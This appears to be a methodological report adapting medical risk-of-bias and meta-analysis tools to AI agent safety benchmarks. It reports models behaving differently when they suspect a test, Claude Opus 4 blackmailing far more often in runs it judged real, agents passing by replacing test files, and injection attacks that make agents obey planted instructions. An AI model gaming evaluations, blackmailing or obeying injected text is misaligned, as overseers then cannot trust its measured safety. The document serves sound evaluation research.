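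A reviewer of agent benchmarks could borrow the idea of a target trial by describing an ideal test and treating each departure from it as a possible source of bias. To measure the rate of successful prompt injection, the ideal test would run the model in its intended scaffold, on cases its developer had never seen, with no sign that it was a test, and would keep a complete and accurate record of what the agent did.

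### Summed scores and shared bias

RoB 2 does not add up points for good conduct. An earlier edition of Cochrane's handbook "emphatically discouraged" scales that produce a summary score, and the US government's health research agency, AHRQ, also advises against composite scores. A total depends on how many points the scale's author gave each item, and it lets thorough documentation make up for a fatal flaw. In 1999, Peter Jüni and colleagues applied 25 quality scales to the same 17 trials of a drug that prevents blood clots. Only the trials rated low-quality showed a clear benefit over the older treatment when six of the scales were used, while only those rated high-quality did with seven others.

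Scales can also leave out important checks. *Recommendations by Cochrane Review Groups for assessment of the risk of bias* (2008) examined the instructions of 50 review groups. All 41 groups that rated components separately told reviewers to check allocation concealment, which means nobody enrolling patients could foresee the next patient's treatment. Only two of the nine groups that used scales did.

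Reviewers need these ratings because pooling does not remove a bias that the studies share. If every result has the same bias b, then:

result i = true value + b + sampling error i

Averaging many results shrinks the sampling error towards zero but leaves the bias b unchanged. Suppose an LLM judge flags 80% of unsafe runs and 5% of safe ones. If an agent's true unsafe rate is 30%, the measured rate averages 0.80 × 30% + 0.05 × 70%, or 27.5%. With 400 runs, the 95% interval is about 23% to 32%, which includes the true rate. Pooling ten such benchmarks that all use this judge narrows the interval to about 26% to 29%, so it no longer includes the true rate.

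Heterogeneity statistics would not detect a bias that shifts every result equally, because it adds nothing to τ² or I². Cochrane also warns that studies can have consistent results and all be flawed. Comparisons between models are less affected. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the measured gap is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1, or 75%, of the true gap, so the order is right but the difference is too small.

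### Domains for agent safety results

The domains below adapt those of RoB 2 to agent benchmarks. They omit random assignment, because researchers can run every model on the same cases, and instead cover models' exposure to the test and their recognition of it. They also divide measurement into the scoring rule and the judge.

| Domain | Signalling question | Documented case | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
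| Exposure to the test | Could the model have trained on these cases? | Some models scored up to 16 points higher on TruthfulQA than on new questions of the same kind | Model looks better than it is |
| Recognition of the test | Does the model behave differently when it suspects a test? | Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 6.5% of runs it called a test and 55.1% of runs it called real | Model looks safer |
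| Departures from the planned set-up | Did the tools and tasks work as intended? | Translation errors broke some tools in the nine-language exercise | Either direction |
| Missing outputs | Did the score use every response? | InjecAgent could score between 38.7% and 100% of a model's responses | Either direction |
| Scoring rule | Could an unsafe or useless agent score well? | Always answering "unsafe" earns 0.69 on R-Judge, and AgentHarm counts failed harmful attempts as safe | Model looks safer |
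| Judge | Is the judge accurate and independent of the model? | GPT-5.4 graded its own AgentHarm runs | Unclear |
| Selection of the result | Did researchers choose the test or metric after seeing results? | Li and colleagues switched to a stronger InjecAgent attack after the basic one rarely worked | Higher unsafe rate |

The unresolved direction of the AgentDojo scores is also a scoring-rule problem. Selective reporting within a study can have good motives. Li and colleagues switched attacks so that they could rank the models, but the resulting unsafe rate is for an attack chosen partly because it succeeded. Wang and colleagues wrote down their analysis rules before each stage of data collection but planned the later stages after seeing earlier results. Their notes have no independent timestamps, and the researchers describe all their analyses as exploratory.

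As in medicine, the rating has to apply to each result rather than to a whole benchmark. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the same AgentHarm tasks with the same judge, but self-grading is a concern only for the GPT-5.4 score.

Reviewers should note conflicts of interest separately. Cochrane's *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* recommends considering how such conflicts might have affected a trial's design and results, and taking them into account when exploring heterogeneity. Model developers produce many of the safety results for their own models. For example, xAI's AgentHarm rate for Grok 4.20 was less than half the rate that Li and colleagues found. The two set-ups differ, so this gap alone is not evidence of bias, but a reviewer should test whether developers report lower rates than other researchers across many models.

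### A constant answer that beats five models

Always answering "unsafe" beats five of the 21 models on R-Judge because of the way F1 combines precision and recall. On any test where π is the share of unsafe records, that constant answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of π. Its score is therefore:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2π / (1 + π)

For R-Judge, where π is 0.527, this gives the constant answer an F1 of 0.690. Five models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the harmless records as safe, the highest share in the panel. But it missed many unsafe records, so its F1 of 0.702 is only 0.012 above that of the constant answer.

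The formula also shows why analysts should not pool F1 scores from different tests. If 80% of the records were unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would score 0.89. A model that judged 80% of unsafe records and 80% of safe records correctly would score 0.62 on a test with 20% unsafe records and 0.86 on a test with 80%. A random-effects meta-analysis would treat that difference as heterogeneity in the model's skill, although only the mix of records had changed.

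A model that gives the same answer for every record scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy, whatever the proportion of each kind of record. But balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a model makes, so Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the full counts of correct and incorrect answers for each kind of record. A reviewer can then calculate any of these measures.

### Missing outputs

Wang and colleagues' robustness scores for InjecAgent cover only responses in the format that the scorer needs. These included all 300 responses from o3-mini but only 116 from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model.

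Reviewers using RoB 2 judge whether data are missing for reasons connected to the outcome. Models with weaker exam results tend to give a smaller share of valid responses (rank correlation 0.55), so they lose more data. A model's valid responses would still be a fair sample if it garbled the others at random, but nobody knows whether an attack that confuses a model's formatting is more or less likely to succeed.

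Clinical trials have a related problem when patients stop taking a drug. Higgins and colleagues recommend analysing everyone in the group to which they were assigned when the question is about the effect of offering a treatment, and warn that analysing only those who followed the plan can cause serious bias. The equivalent for a benchmark is to keep all 300 attacks in the denominator, so the analyst must decide how to count invalid responses. An invalid response could count as safe in a scaffold that rejects malformed tool calls, because it does no harm there. A more tolerant scaffold might parse the same response and carry out the attack. The choice depends on whether the analyst wants to estimate the safety of one particular system or of the model in general.

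### Failed attempts that count as safe

AgentHarm's harm score ignores whether the agent refused, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and gets stuck looks as safe as one that declines. In rough terms:

harm score = share of tasks attempted × average share completed when attempted

An agent that refuses 75% of harmful requests and completes 80% of the rest has a harm score of 20%. An agent that refuses nothing but completes only 20% of each task has the same score, so a pooled score would treat the two as equally safe. But if better tools raised both agents' completion to 80%, the first agent's harm score would stay at 20% and the second's would rise to 80%.

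Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared. But among its valid responses on InjecAgent, it resisted only 32% of attacks, and it scored close to chance on the GPQA science exam. Such a weak model may have scored well on AgentHarm because it failed at complicated tasks rather than refusing them, but only its refusal rate could confirm this.

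AgentHarm scores still have some use despite this flaw. The agents' refusal rates, as measured by another language model, correlated with their safety scores at 0.69. When Wang and colleagues replaced the safety score with this refusal rate, AgentHarm's correlation with their jailbreak test fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. Incompetence therefore does not explain most of the agreement between the two tests.

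### Judges that grade themselves

GPT-5.4 graded its own AgentHarm runs and tied for the best harm score at 4%, equivalent to two complete tasks out of 50. Qwen 3.5 Plus got the same score without grading itself, so a model can score this low without favouritism. But a small grading error could change the ranking. If GPT-5.4 had missed another two tasks' worth of its own harm, its true score would be 8%, and it would drop from joint first to fifth of the 11 models.

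When ODCV-Bench tests a model from the same family as one of its four judges, it uses the median grade of the other three, so that no judge can favour its own family. The judges agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. However, all four judges can still be lenient in the same way.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence about absolute rates. Wang and colleagues regraded two of their tests with a different language model, and the models' new scores correlated with the originals at 0.97 and 0.98. But a judge that missed exactly half of every model's unsafe acts would still give scores that correlated perfectly with an accurate judge's. These checks therefore support the rankings, but estimating an absolute unsafe rate requires people to label a sample of runs, including runs that the judge passed.

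### Exposure to the test and recognition of it

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test cases. To measure it, Jacob Haimes and colleagues wrote new questions to match those of TruthfulQA, a public test of whether chatbots repeat common misconceptions. Some of the 20 models they tested scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the public questions than on the new ones.

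Contamination is harder to define for safety benchmarks than for knowledge benchmarks. A developer that trains a model to refuse known attacks has made it safer against those attacks, so its better score is partly genuine, but it is a mistake to assume that the improvement extends to new cases. The audit by Chen and colleagues imitates an extreme form of this problem. Its safety rules were designed to give the agent a perfect score on the original cases, but they did not prevent many failures in new ones.

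Benchmark developers can keep some cases private, encrypt the files, or add a unique string of text that lets companies filter the benchmark out of their training data. Each method has a drawback. If outside researchers cannot see the cases, for example, they cannot check the scoring, and several of the errors described above were found because the data were public.

A model that has never seen a case may still recognise it as a test. Li and colleagues say that benchmarks should cover control risks, including agents that behave safely under evaluation but pursue other aims in deployment. They add that realistic tests of this are still limited. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did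 better on records of agents than on ordinary chats.

Models also behave differently when they think they are being tested. In the fictional blackmail scenarios that Wang and colleagues later reused, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it judged to be real and 6.5% of those it judged to be tests. If it judged half of all runs to be tests, the overall blackmail rate would be 31%, well below the 55.1% in runs it judged to be real.

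That comparison does not prove that recognition caused the restraint, because something else about a run could have affected both the model's verdict and its behaviour. A 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI provides stronger evidence because it directly manipulated the models' awareness of being tested. Covert misconduct became less common when that awareness increased and more common when it decreased.

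Comparing models does not cancel this bias. If one model recognises tests more often than another, its unsafe rate falls by more, and it scores better on the benchmark for a reason that may not apply in use. Pooling more sandbox tests would not help either if models can recognise all of them from the same artificial details.

### What the existing checklists check

Three instruments already rate AI benchmarks. The first, for agent benchmarks, is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Its criteria cover whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, whether the scorer identifies success correctly, and whether the developers report the benchmark's limits.

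Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten agent benchmarks, all of which test ability. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time because some requests were impossible and the correct response left the database unchanged. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. On SWE-Lancer, which tests programming, an agent could replace the test files and score 100% without solving anything. In OSWorld, by contrast, changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 percentage points.

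Benchmark developers can also use the checklist on their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to its own benchmark of AI research agents. The final version removes shortcuts found in pilot runs, and the paper identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main remaining gap.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) assesses AI benchmarks in general, from design to maintenance. Most of the 24 benchmarks it scored neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) presents BenchRisk, which lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision. Each failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and a benchmark earns points for reducing either. For example, letting developers run a test without limit has a severity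 of 0.8. MLCommons' AILuminate restricts access, which cuts the likelihood by 70% and earns 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.56 points.

| | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | BetterBench | BenchRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Tasks, scoring, reporting | Design, code, documentation, maintenance | Coverage, clarity, consistency, correctness, longevity |
| Size | 43 checks | 46 criteria | 57 failure modes, 196 mitigations |
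| Benchmarks rated | 10, for agents | 24, for AI in general | 26, mostly for language models |
| Points | 0 or 1 per check, averaged | 0, 5, 10 or 15 per criterion, averaged | Reduction in severity × likelihood, added up |
| Check on the ratings | Experiments to confirm the flaws | At least two raters, who then reach a consensus | Kappa of 0.53 among five raters on one benchmark |

All three instruments turn their ratings into averages or totals, against Cochrane's advice. An average can hide a very low score on one dimension. In BenchRisk, WinoGrande, a set of language puzzles, has the third-highest mean of the 26 benchmarks (51 out of 100), although it scores 4 for longevity. If the worst dimension determined the rating, as in RoB 2, 17 benchmarks would rank above it. McGregor and colleagues publish each benchmark's lowest score as well as its mean, so readers can make this comparison.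 They also found no significant relationship between BenchRisk and BetterBench scores, which they attribute to the instruments measuring different things. A benchmark that scores well on one may therefore score poorly on the other.

The kappa of 0.53 means moderate agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five raters, all BenchRisk authors, gave the same answer for 117 of the 196 mitigations. BetterBench's consensus scores do not show how often its raters initially disagreed. Raters using medical tools can also disagree. In a 2020 test of RoB 2, Silvia Minozzi and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.16 for the overall judgement. Reviews of benchmarks should therefore use two independent raters and publish their separate answers and reasons.

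AILuminate has the highest BenchRisk score, but some people worked on both projects, which is a conflict of interest. McGregor and colleagues mark the overlap in their BenchRisk results, but they also plan to let benchmark authors score their own benchmarks without providing evidence.

Using the checklists together would reveal many of the flaws described above, but they leave important gaps for agent safety. They rate a benchmark as its developers built it, whereas the bias in GPT-5.4's AgentHarm score came from how a later team ran the test. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist does not cover whether agents can recognise a test. BenchRisk leaves out failure modes specific to simulators, although most agent safety benchmarks simulate their environments.

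Safety benchmarks also need a different kind of baseline. A do-nothing agent exposed a flaw in τ-bench because it should fail a test of ability, but on a test that reports only safety, it gets a perfect score by design. Developers could run agents that refuse everything, do nothing, or always give the same verdict, and publish their scores next to the models' scores so that readers can see how much of a model's score requires any judgement about safety.

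### Using the ratings

A reviewer who finds a serious risk of bias in a benchmark result can exclude the result, show how much the conclusion depends on it, or adjust it with a statistical model. InjecAgent's missing outputs can illustrate all three options.

Cochrane advises reviewers using ROBINS-I to leave results at critical risk of bias out of every analysis, though they may list them in a separate table. Wang and colleagues applied a similar rule to R-Judge, dropping any model with less than 90% valid output. Applying their rule to InjecAgent would leave only eight of the 22 models and raise average robustness from 71% to 85%. Much of that rise would come from dropping weaker models, including all those below 60%, so the higher average would describe a different group of models.

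A sensitivity analysis keeps the results and varies the doubtful assumption. Cochrane's *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies* encourages it even for reviewers who restrict their main analysis to the better studies. With missing outputs, the analyst can calculate the two most extreme answers. If v is the share of valid responses and c is the robustness among them, then:

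lowest possible robustness = v × c (every invalid response counts as a successful attack)

highest possible robustness = v × c + (1 − v) (every invalid response counts as safe)

The distance between the bounds is simply the share of missing responses.

| Model | Valid responses out of 300 | Robustness, valid only | Invalid count as attacks | Invalid count as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
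| GPT-4.1 nano | 248 | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 238 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 297 | 71.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| Nova Pro | 275 | 60.4% | 55.3% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 116 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| Average of all 22 models | 250 | 71% | 61% | 78% |

GPT-4.1 nano ranks second of the 22 models on valid responses but eighth if invalid ones count as attacks, while o3-mini rises from eighth to third. Llama 3.1 8B could be anything from one of the worst models to slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 132 of the 231 pairs of models, one model's lowest possible score is above the other's highest, so their order is the same however the invalid responses are counted. The order of the other 99 pairs depends on the invalid responses, even before allowing for chance.

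Claude 3 Haiku's lead over Nova Pro on InjecAgent is fairly secure, although their order on the overall average was fragile. Claude 3 Haiku resisted 183 attacks and Nova Pro resisted 166. To overtake it, Nova Pro would need to have resisted at least 18 more of its 25 attacks with missing results than Claude 3 Haiku did of its 62, which is possible but unlikely. Wang and colleagues recalculated InjecAgent's correlations with their other tests under both extremes, and none of their main conclusions changed.

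Bounds become too wide to be useful when many outputs are missing. A bias model replaces the extreme cases behind the bounds with an explicit assumption. For example, the analyst could assume that the odds of resisting an attack are half as high in invalid responses as in valid ones. Claude 3 Haiku resisted the attack in 183 valid responses and failed to in 55, which gives odds of 3.3. The assumed odds for its 62 invalid responses are therefore 1.7, or a resistance rate of 62%. Its adjusted robustness is (183 + 0.62 × 62) / 300, or 74%. The same calculation gives 59% for Nova Pro and 24% for Llama 3.1 8B.

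The factor of one half is illustrative. A researcher could estimate it by reading a sample of the invalid responses and recording what each model was trying to do. The adjusted result should also include the remaining uncertainty about the bias. If that uncertainty has variance σ² and is independent between studies, the random-effects weight changes from 1/(v + τ²) to 1/(v + τ² + σ²), where v is the sampling variance. This keeps a very large benchmark with a scorer of uncertain accuracy from dominating the average. If several benchmarks share a judge or a flaw, their errors are correlated, and the meta-analysis has to account for that correlation or the pooled interval will again be too narrow.

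Test recognition is the hardest bias to bound. Analysts can bound the effect of missing responses because they know how many are missing. But if a model may have recognized every run as a test, a measured unsafe rate of 5% is compatible with almost any rate in real use. Existing scores cannot narrow this range, so researchers would need new experiments that vary how realistic the test looks to the model.

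## Which results are missing

When a whole benchmark result is missing, and not just some of a model's responses, readers may not know that anyone ran the test. If researchers, sponsors or journals decide whether to publish a result based on what it shows, the published results are a biased sample of all the results. Medical researchers call this publication bias.

The best-known measurement of publication bias comes from antidepressants. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with the US Food and Drug Administration's files on 74 trials. Judging by the journals, 94% of the trials had positive results, but according to the agency's own analyses, 51% did. They could make the comparison because drug companies had to register these trials with the agency, whereas developers of AI agents can usually test a model without telling anyone.

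### Four kinds of gap

| What is missing | Example | Likely effect on a pooled unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| A whole study | A developer tests a model privately and publishes nothing | Too low, if developers hold back bad results |
| One outcome of a published study | A paper gives the attack success rate but not the share of ordinary tasks completed | None on the rate itself, but useless agents look good |
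| A test condition | Researchers try two attacks and publish results for the one that worked | Too high |
| A model–benchmark pair that nobody ran | Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm score | Depends on why nobody ran it |

Outside researchers can publish a whole study more easily than medical researchers can, because anyone can post a preprint. Solanke found that about 36% of safety benchmarks with a known place of publication exist only as preprints. Reviewers who search only peer-reviewed work would miss these benchmarks, and would miss a larger share for some risks than for others. In Li and colleagues' survey, five of the seven benchmarks on agents' memory had passed peer review by early 2026, compared with only one of the six on autonomy, which test for behaviour such as sabotage and resistance to shutdown.

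Most possible model–benchmark pairs have no result. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database of AI test results of all kinds. In May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. That makes about 50 million possible pairs, of which more than 99% probably have no result.

A missing result causes bias only if the reason it is missing is related to safety. The request limits that left Llama 4 Maverick without an AgentHarm score are probably unrelated to how the model would have scored. But researchers tend to stop running a benchmark once most models do well on it. New models then have results mainly from harder tests, which makes them look less safe on average. Old benchmarks can also stop working. Solanke classifies the code repositories of 137 of the 195 catalogued benchmarks as stale, so these benchmarks may need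 repairs before they can be run on a new model.

### Incentives in opposite directions

In medicine, most of the pressure is towards results that make a treatment look effective. Agent safety results come from groups with conflicting interests. Researchers who publish a new benchmark benefit from high failure rates, because a test that every model passes attracts little attention, while developers benefit from low ones. Researchers who propose a new defence want a low failure rate with the defence and a high one without it, so their baseline figures may be too high and the measured effect of the defence too large.

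Developers and benchmark authors can both shift a reported unsafe rate substantially by choosing which results to publish, even when the results differ only by chance. Suppose an agent's true unsafe rate is 20% and each test has 50 independent cases. A developer who ran ten such tests and published only the lowest result would report about 12% on average. A benchmark author who tried ten equally effective attacks and published only the highest would report about 29%. Both would have recorded every run correctly. Averaging the two published figures gives roughly 20%, but only because the two biases happen to be about the same size.

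Li and colleagues made a choice of this kind when they switched to InjecAgent's stronger attack after the basic one rarely worked. They did choose the cases by a simple rule, taking the first 25 of each of two types, so they could not have picked cases by their results. The switch was reasonable for comparing models, since every model faced the same attack, but it inflates any estimate of how often these models obey planted instructions.

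The bias probably differs between models. Ten of the 12 models still scored 0% with the stronger wording, so the switch can have made little difference to them. Llama 4 Maverick scored 42%. If the stronger wording multiplied its odds by 2.8, as it did GPT-4's, its rate with the basic wording would be about 20%. Publishing both sets of results would have let readers use whichever fitted their question.

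### Private testing on a leaderboard

The clearest evidence of selective reporting by developers comes from Chatbot Arena, a test of chatbot quality. People compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into a score for each chatbot. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the Arena let a small group of developers test several versions privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covers.

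*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A chatbot with a 100-point lead on the Arena's scale would win about 64% of comparisons. The paper also reports an experiment on the real leaderboard, in which submitting several versions gave an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

Developers could gain in the same way on a safety benchmark. Choosing the safest of ten versions is good practice if they really differ, but the winning score includes some luck. A developer can remove that part by testing the chosen version again on new cases and publishing the second result.

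### Funnel plots and Egger's test

Medical reviewers often use a funnel plot to look for missing studies. They plot each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies vary more by chance, so a complete set of results should spread out evenly towards the bottom, like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one bottom corner is empty.

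Matthias Egger and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in 1997. In one form, the analyst fits a straight line:

yᵢ = a + b × SEᵢ

Here yᵢ is the result of study i, SEᵢ is its standard error, and each study has a weight of 1/SEᵢ². Without bias or other differences between small and large studies, b should be close to zero. A value far from zero means that less precise studies give systematically different results.

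The test works poorly for unsafe rates because the standard error depends on the rate as well as the number of cases. For the log odds of an unsafe rate p from n cases, it is:

SE = 1 / √(np(1 − p))

| Unsafe rate | Standard error with 50 cases | Cases needed for a standard error of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 | 50 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 78 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 139 |
| 4% | 0.72 | 326 |

Low rates therefore appear near the bottom of the plot and rates around 50% near the top, even if every benchmark has the same number of cases. This pattern can produce a false positive in Egger's test, as the AgentHarm results in Li and colleagues' comparison show. All 11 models faced 50 tasks, and nobody chose which of the 11 results to publish. The test still gives b = −8.9 and a p-value of about 0.004, which a reviewer would normally read as strong evidence of missing results. A reviewer would usually have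 several benchmarks for one model rather than 11 models on one benchmark, but the same link between rate and standard error would affect both.

An analyst can avoid that link with the arcsine transformation, which replaces p with the arcsine of √p. The standard error is then about 1/(2√n), which depends only on the number of cases. It is 0.07 for all 11 AgentHarm results, so the points lie on one horizontal line and there is no funnel to examine.

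Even when benchmarks differ in size, the differences are little help in detecting missing results. A small drug trial needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, and its sponsor can abandon it cheaply, so small trials with weak effects are the most likely to go unpublished. Benchmark size, by contrast, depends mainly on how hard the cases are to write and run. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, each with a single tool reply, while ODCV-Bench has 80 that run in working containers. If realistic environments provoke more unsafe behaviour, small benchmarks will show higher rates of it. A funnel plot would then be lopsided even if every result were public.

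There are also too few benchmarks per model to test for asymmetry. Cochrane usually advises running such tests only with at least ten studies, because smaller sets rarely let a reviewer distinguish bias from chance. Li and colleagues' comparison has at most four results for each model.

### Trim-and-fill and selection models

Some methods try to correct the estimate as well as detect the bias. In trim-and-fill, which Sue Duval and Richard Tweedie introduced in 2000, the analyst removes the most extreme results from the crowded side of the funnel until the rest look symmetrical, and recalculates the mean. The analyst then restores the removed results and adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side.

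Trim-and-fill with fixed-effect weights adds four imaginary models to the 11 AgentHarm results. The added models have unsafe rates between 58% and 68% and raise the mean from 18% to 23%. Only one model is actually missing, and the method uses no information about it.

Trim-and-fill also assumes that the missing results are all on one side of the funnel plot. If developers withhold high rates and benchmark authors withhold low ones, both sides lose results, and the plot may look symmetrical enough that an analyst would find nothing to correct.

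A selection model describes the process that removes results. If f(y) is the distribution of all results and w(y) is the chance that someone publishes a result of y, the published results follow a distribution proportional to w(y) × f(y). An analyst who knows w can weight each published result by 1/w(y) to make up for similar results that are missing.

Suppose a developer runs ten tests of equal size, five with an unsafe rate of 5% and five with 25%, so the true mean is 15%. It publishes all five low results and two of the high ones, and the published mean is 10.7%. If the analyst knows that high results had a 40% chance of publication, they can weight each published high result by 2.5, which gives a corrected mean of 15%. If the analyst wrongly assumes an 80% chance, the corrected mean is only 11.7%.

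In medicine, the probability that a result is published, w, usually changes at a p-value of 0.05, because statistically significant results are easier to publish. An absolute unsafe rate has no such threshold, since nobody is testing whether the rate is zero. Comparisons between two models, or between an agent with and without a safeguard, do have p-values, so selection models suit them better. Estimating w takes many studies, so an analyst with only four benchmarks has to assume several versions of w and report how much the pooled estimate changes.

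### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators who work with developers can see results that the public cannot. This gap remains if the developer controls what the evaluators publish. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The sample contract terms it printed there treated an evaluator's own findings about unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI also said that payment never depended on the results.

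In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

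OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors already included time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay can protect users, but if OpenAI fixes the model in the meantime, the published result describes a version no longer in use.

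Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them at length.

| | OpenAI's sample contracts, 2025 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to publish | OpenAI had to approve in writing | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| What the company can remove | Confidential information, including findings about unreleased models | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
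| What the evaluator can say about the limits | The terms themselves were confidential | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions |

Apollo also cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

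METR's first assessment under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier exercise with four developers, states that no redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where noted.

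METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is useful to someone deciding whether to trust the company, but much less useful for a meta-analysis, which needs an estimate and a standard error for each result.

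Letting evaluators describe missing results helps analysts, even if the developer never publishes those results. Suppose a developer runs six equally large safety tests and publishes four, with an average unsafe rate of 5%. If an evaluator can reveal only that two more tests exist, the average of all six could be anywhere from 3% to 37%. If the evaluator can add that both withheld rates were below 20%, the upper limit falls to 10%.

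Restricted access can limit the evidence before any of it is redacted. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised outside researchers employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats its right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

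None of these arrangements would count as fully independent under the test in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which includes being able to publish without restriction and to continue the work without the provider's consent. The paper also points out that people who design tests often cannot run them. In the international exercise that tested agents in nine languages, Kenya's institute wrote tasks and tools about fraud, but there is no record of it running the models. An institute in that position depends on others to fill the gaps in its results.

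The terms of embedded evaluation could still change. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Registration, shared databases and living reviews

Registering a test in advance would deal with conditions chosen after the fact. Before running anything, the researchers would deposit a dated plan with a third party, naming the model versions, scaffold, cases, attack, judge and main metric, and the rule for changing any of them. Li and colleagues could have registered a plan to start with InjecAgent's basic attack, switch to the stronger one if most models scored near zero, and publish both sets of results. Their proposed reporting standard for new benchmarks has eight items, such as severity-weighted scores and checks on LLM judges, but none requires researchers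 to report which settings they tried and dropped.

Registration is harder to enforce for benchmarks than for drug trials. A trial takes years and involves hospitals and patients, so people would notice if the sponsor registered it after seeing the results. But a developer can run a public benchmark in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. The benchmark's owner could address this by keeping the cases private, running every test itself and publishing the number of attempts. Chatbot Arena had a record of private tests, but its policy let developers withhold the scores.

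Shared databases help with results that exist but are hard to find or compare. The format that Batzner and colleagues designed records who ran each test, the model's settings and how the metric works. It also records whether a lower score is better, which would have prevented the confusion over the direction of the AgentDojo scores. Accepted records cannot be changed, and the database keeps conflicting results side by side, such as the scores of 63.7 and 48.8 that different software gave Meta's LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge exam.

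The database also records whether each result came from the model's developer or an independent party. With enough pairs of developer and independent results for the same model and benchmark, an analyst could measure directly whether developers report lower unsafe rates. That would be better evidence of selective reporting than a funnel plot, provided both parties used similar scaffolds and attacks. However, to attract contributions, the database accepts records with missing settings, so some pairs would not be comparable. It also cannot include unreleased results.

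New models keep creating gaps in the results, so an ordinary review is soon out of date. Takita and colleagues' 2025 review of AI diagnosis, for example, covered studies only up to June 2024. Cochrane handles fast-moving subjects with living systematic reviews, which reviewers update whenever important new evidence appears. Reviewers of agent benchmarks could keep their estimates of each benchmark's difficulty and each judge's errors, and make new estimates only for the new model.

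Frequent updates make false findings more likely. If two models are equally safe and reviewers test the difference at the 5% level after each update, they have about a 14% chance of finding a false difference within five updates and 19% within ten. Reviewers can keep the overall risk at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each update. They also need to record the exact version and date of every model, because a developer can change a model without renaming it, and pooling old and new results would then mix two different systems.

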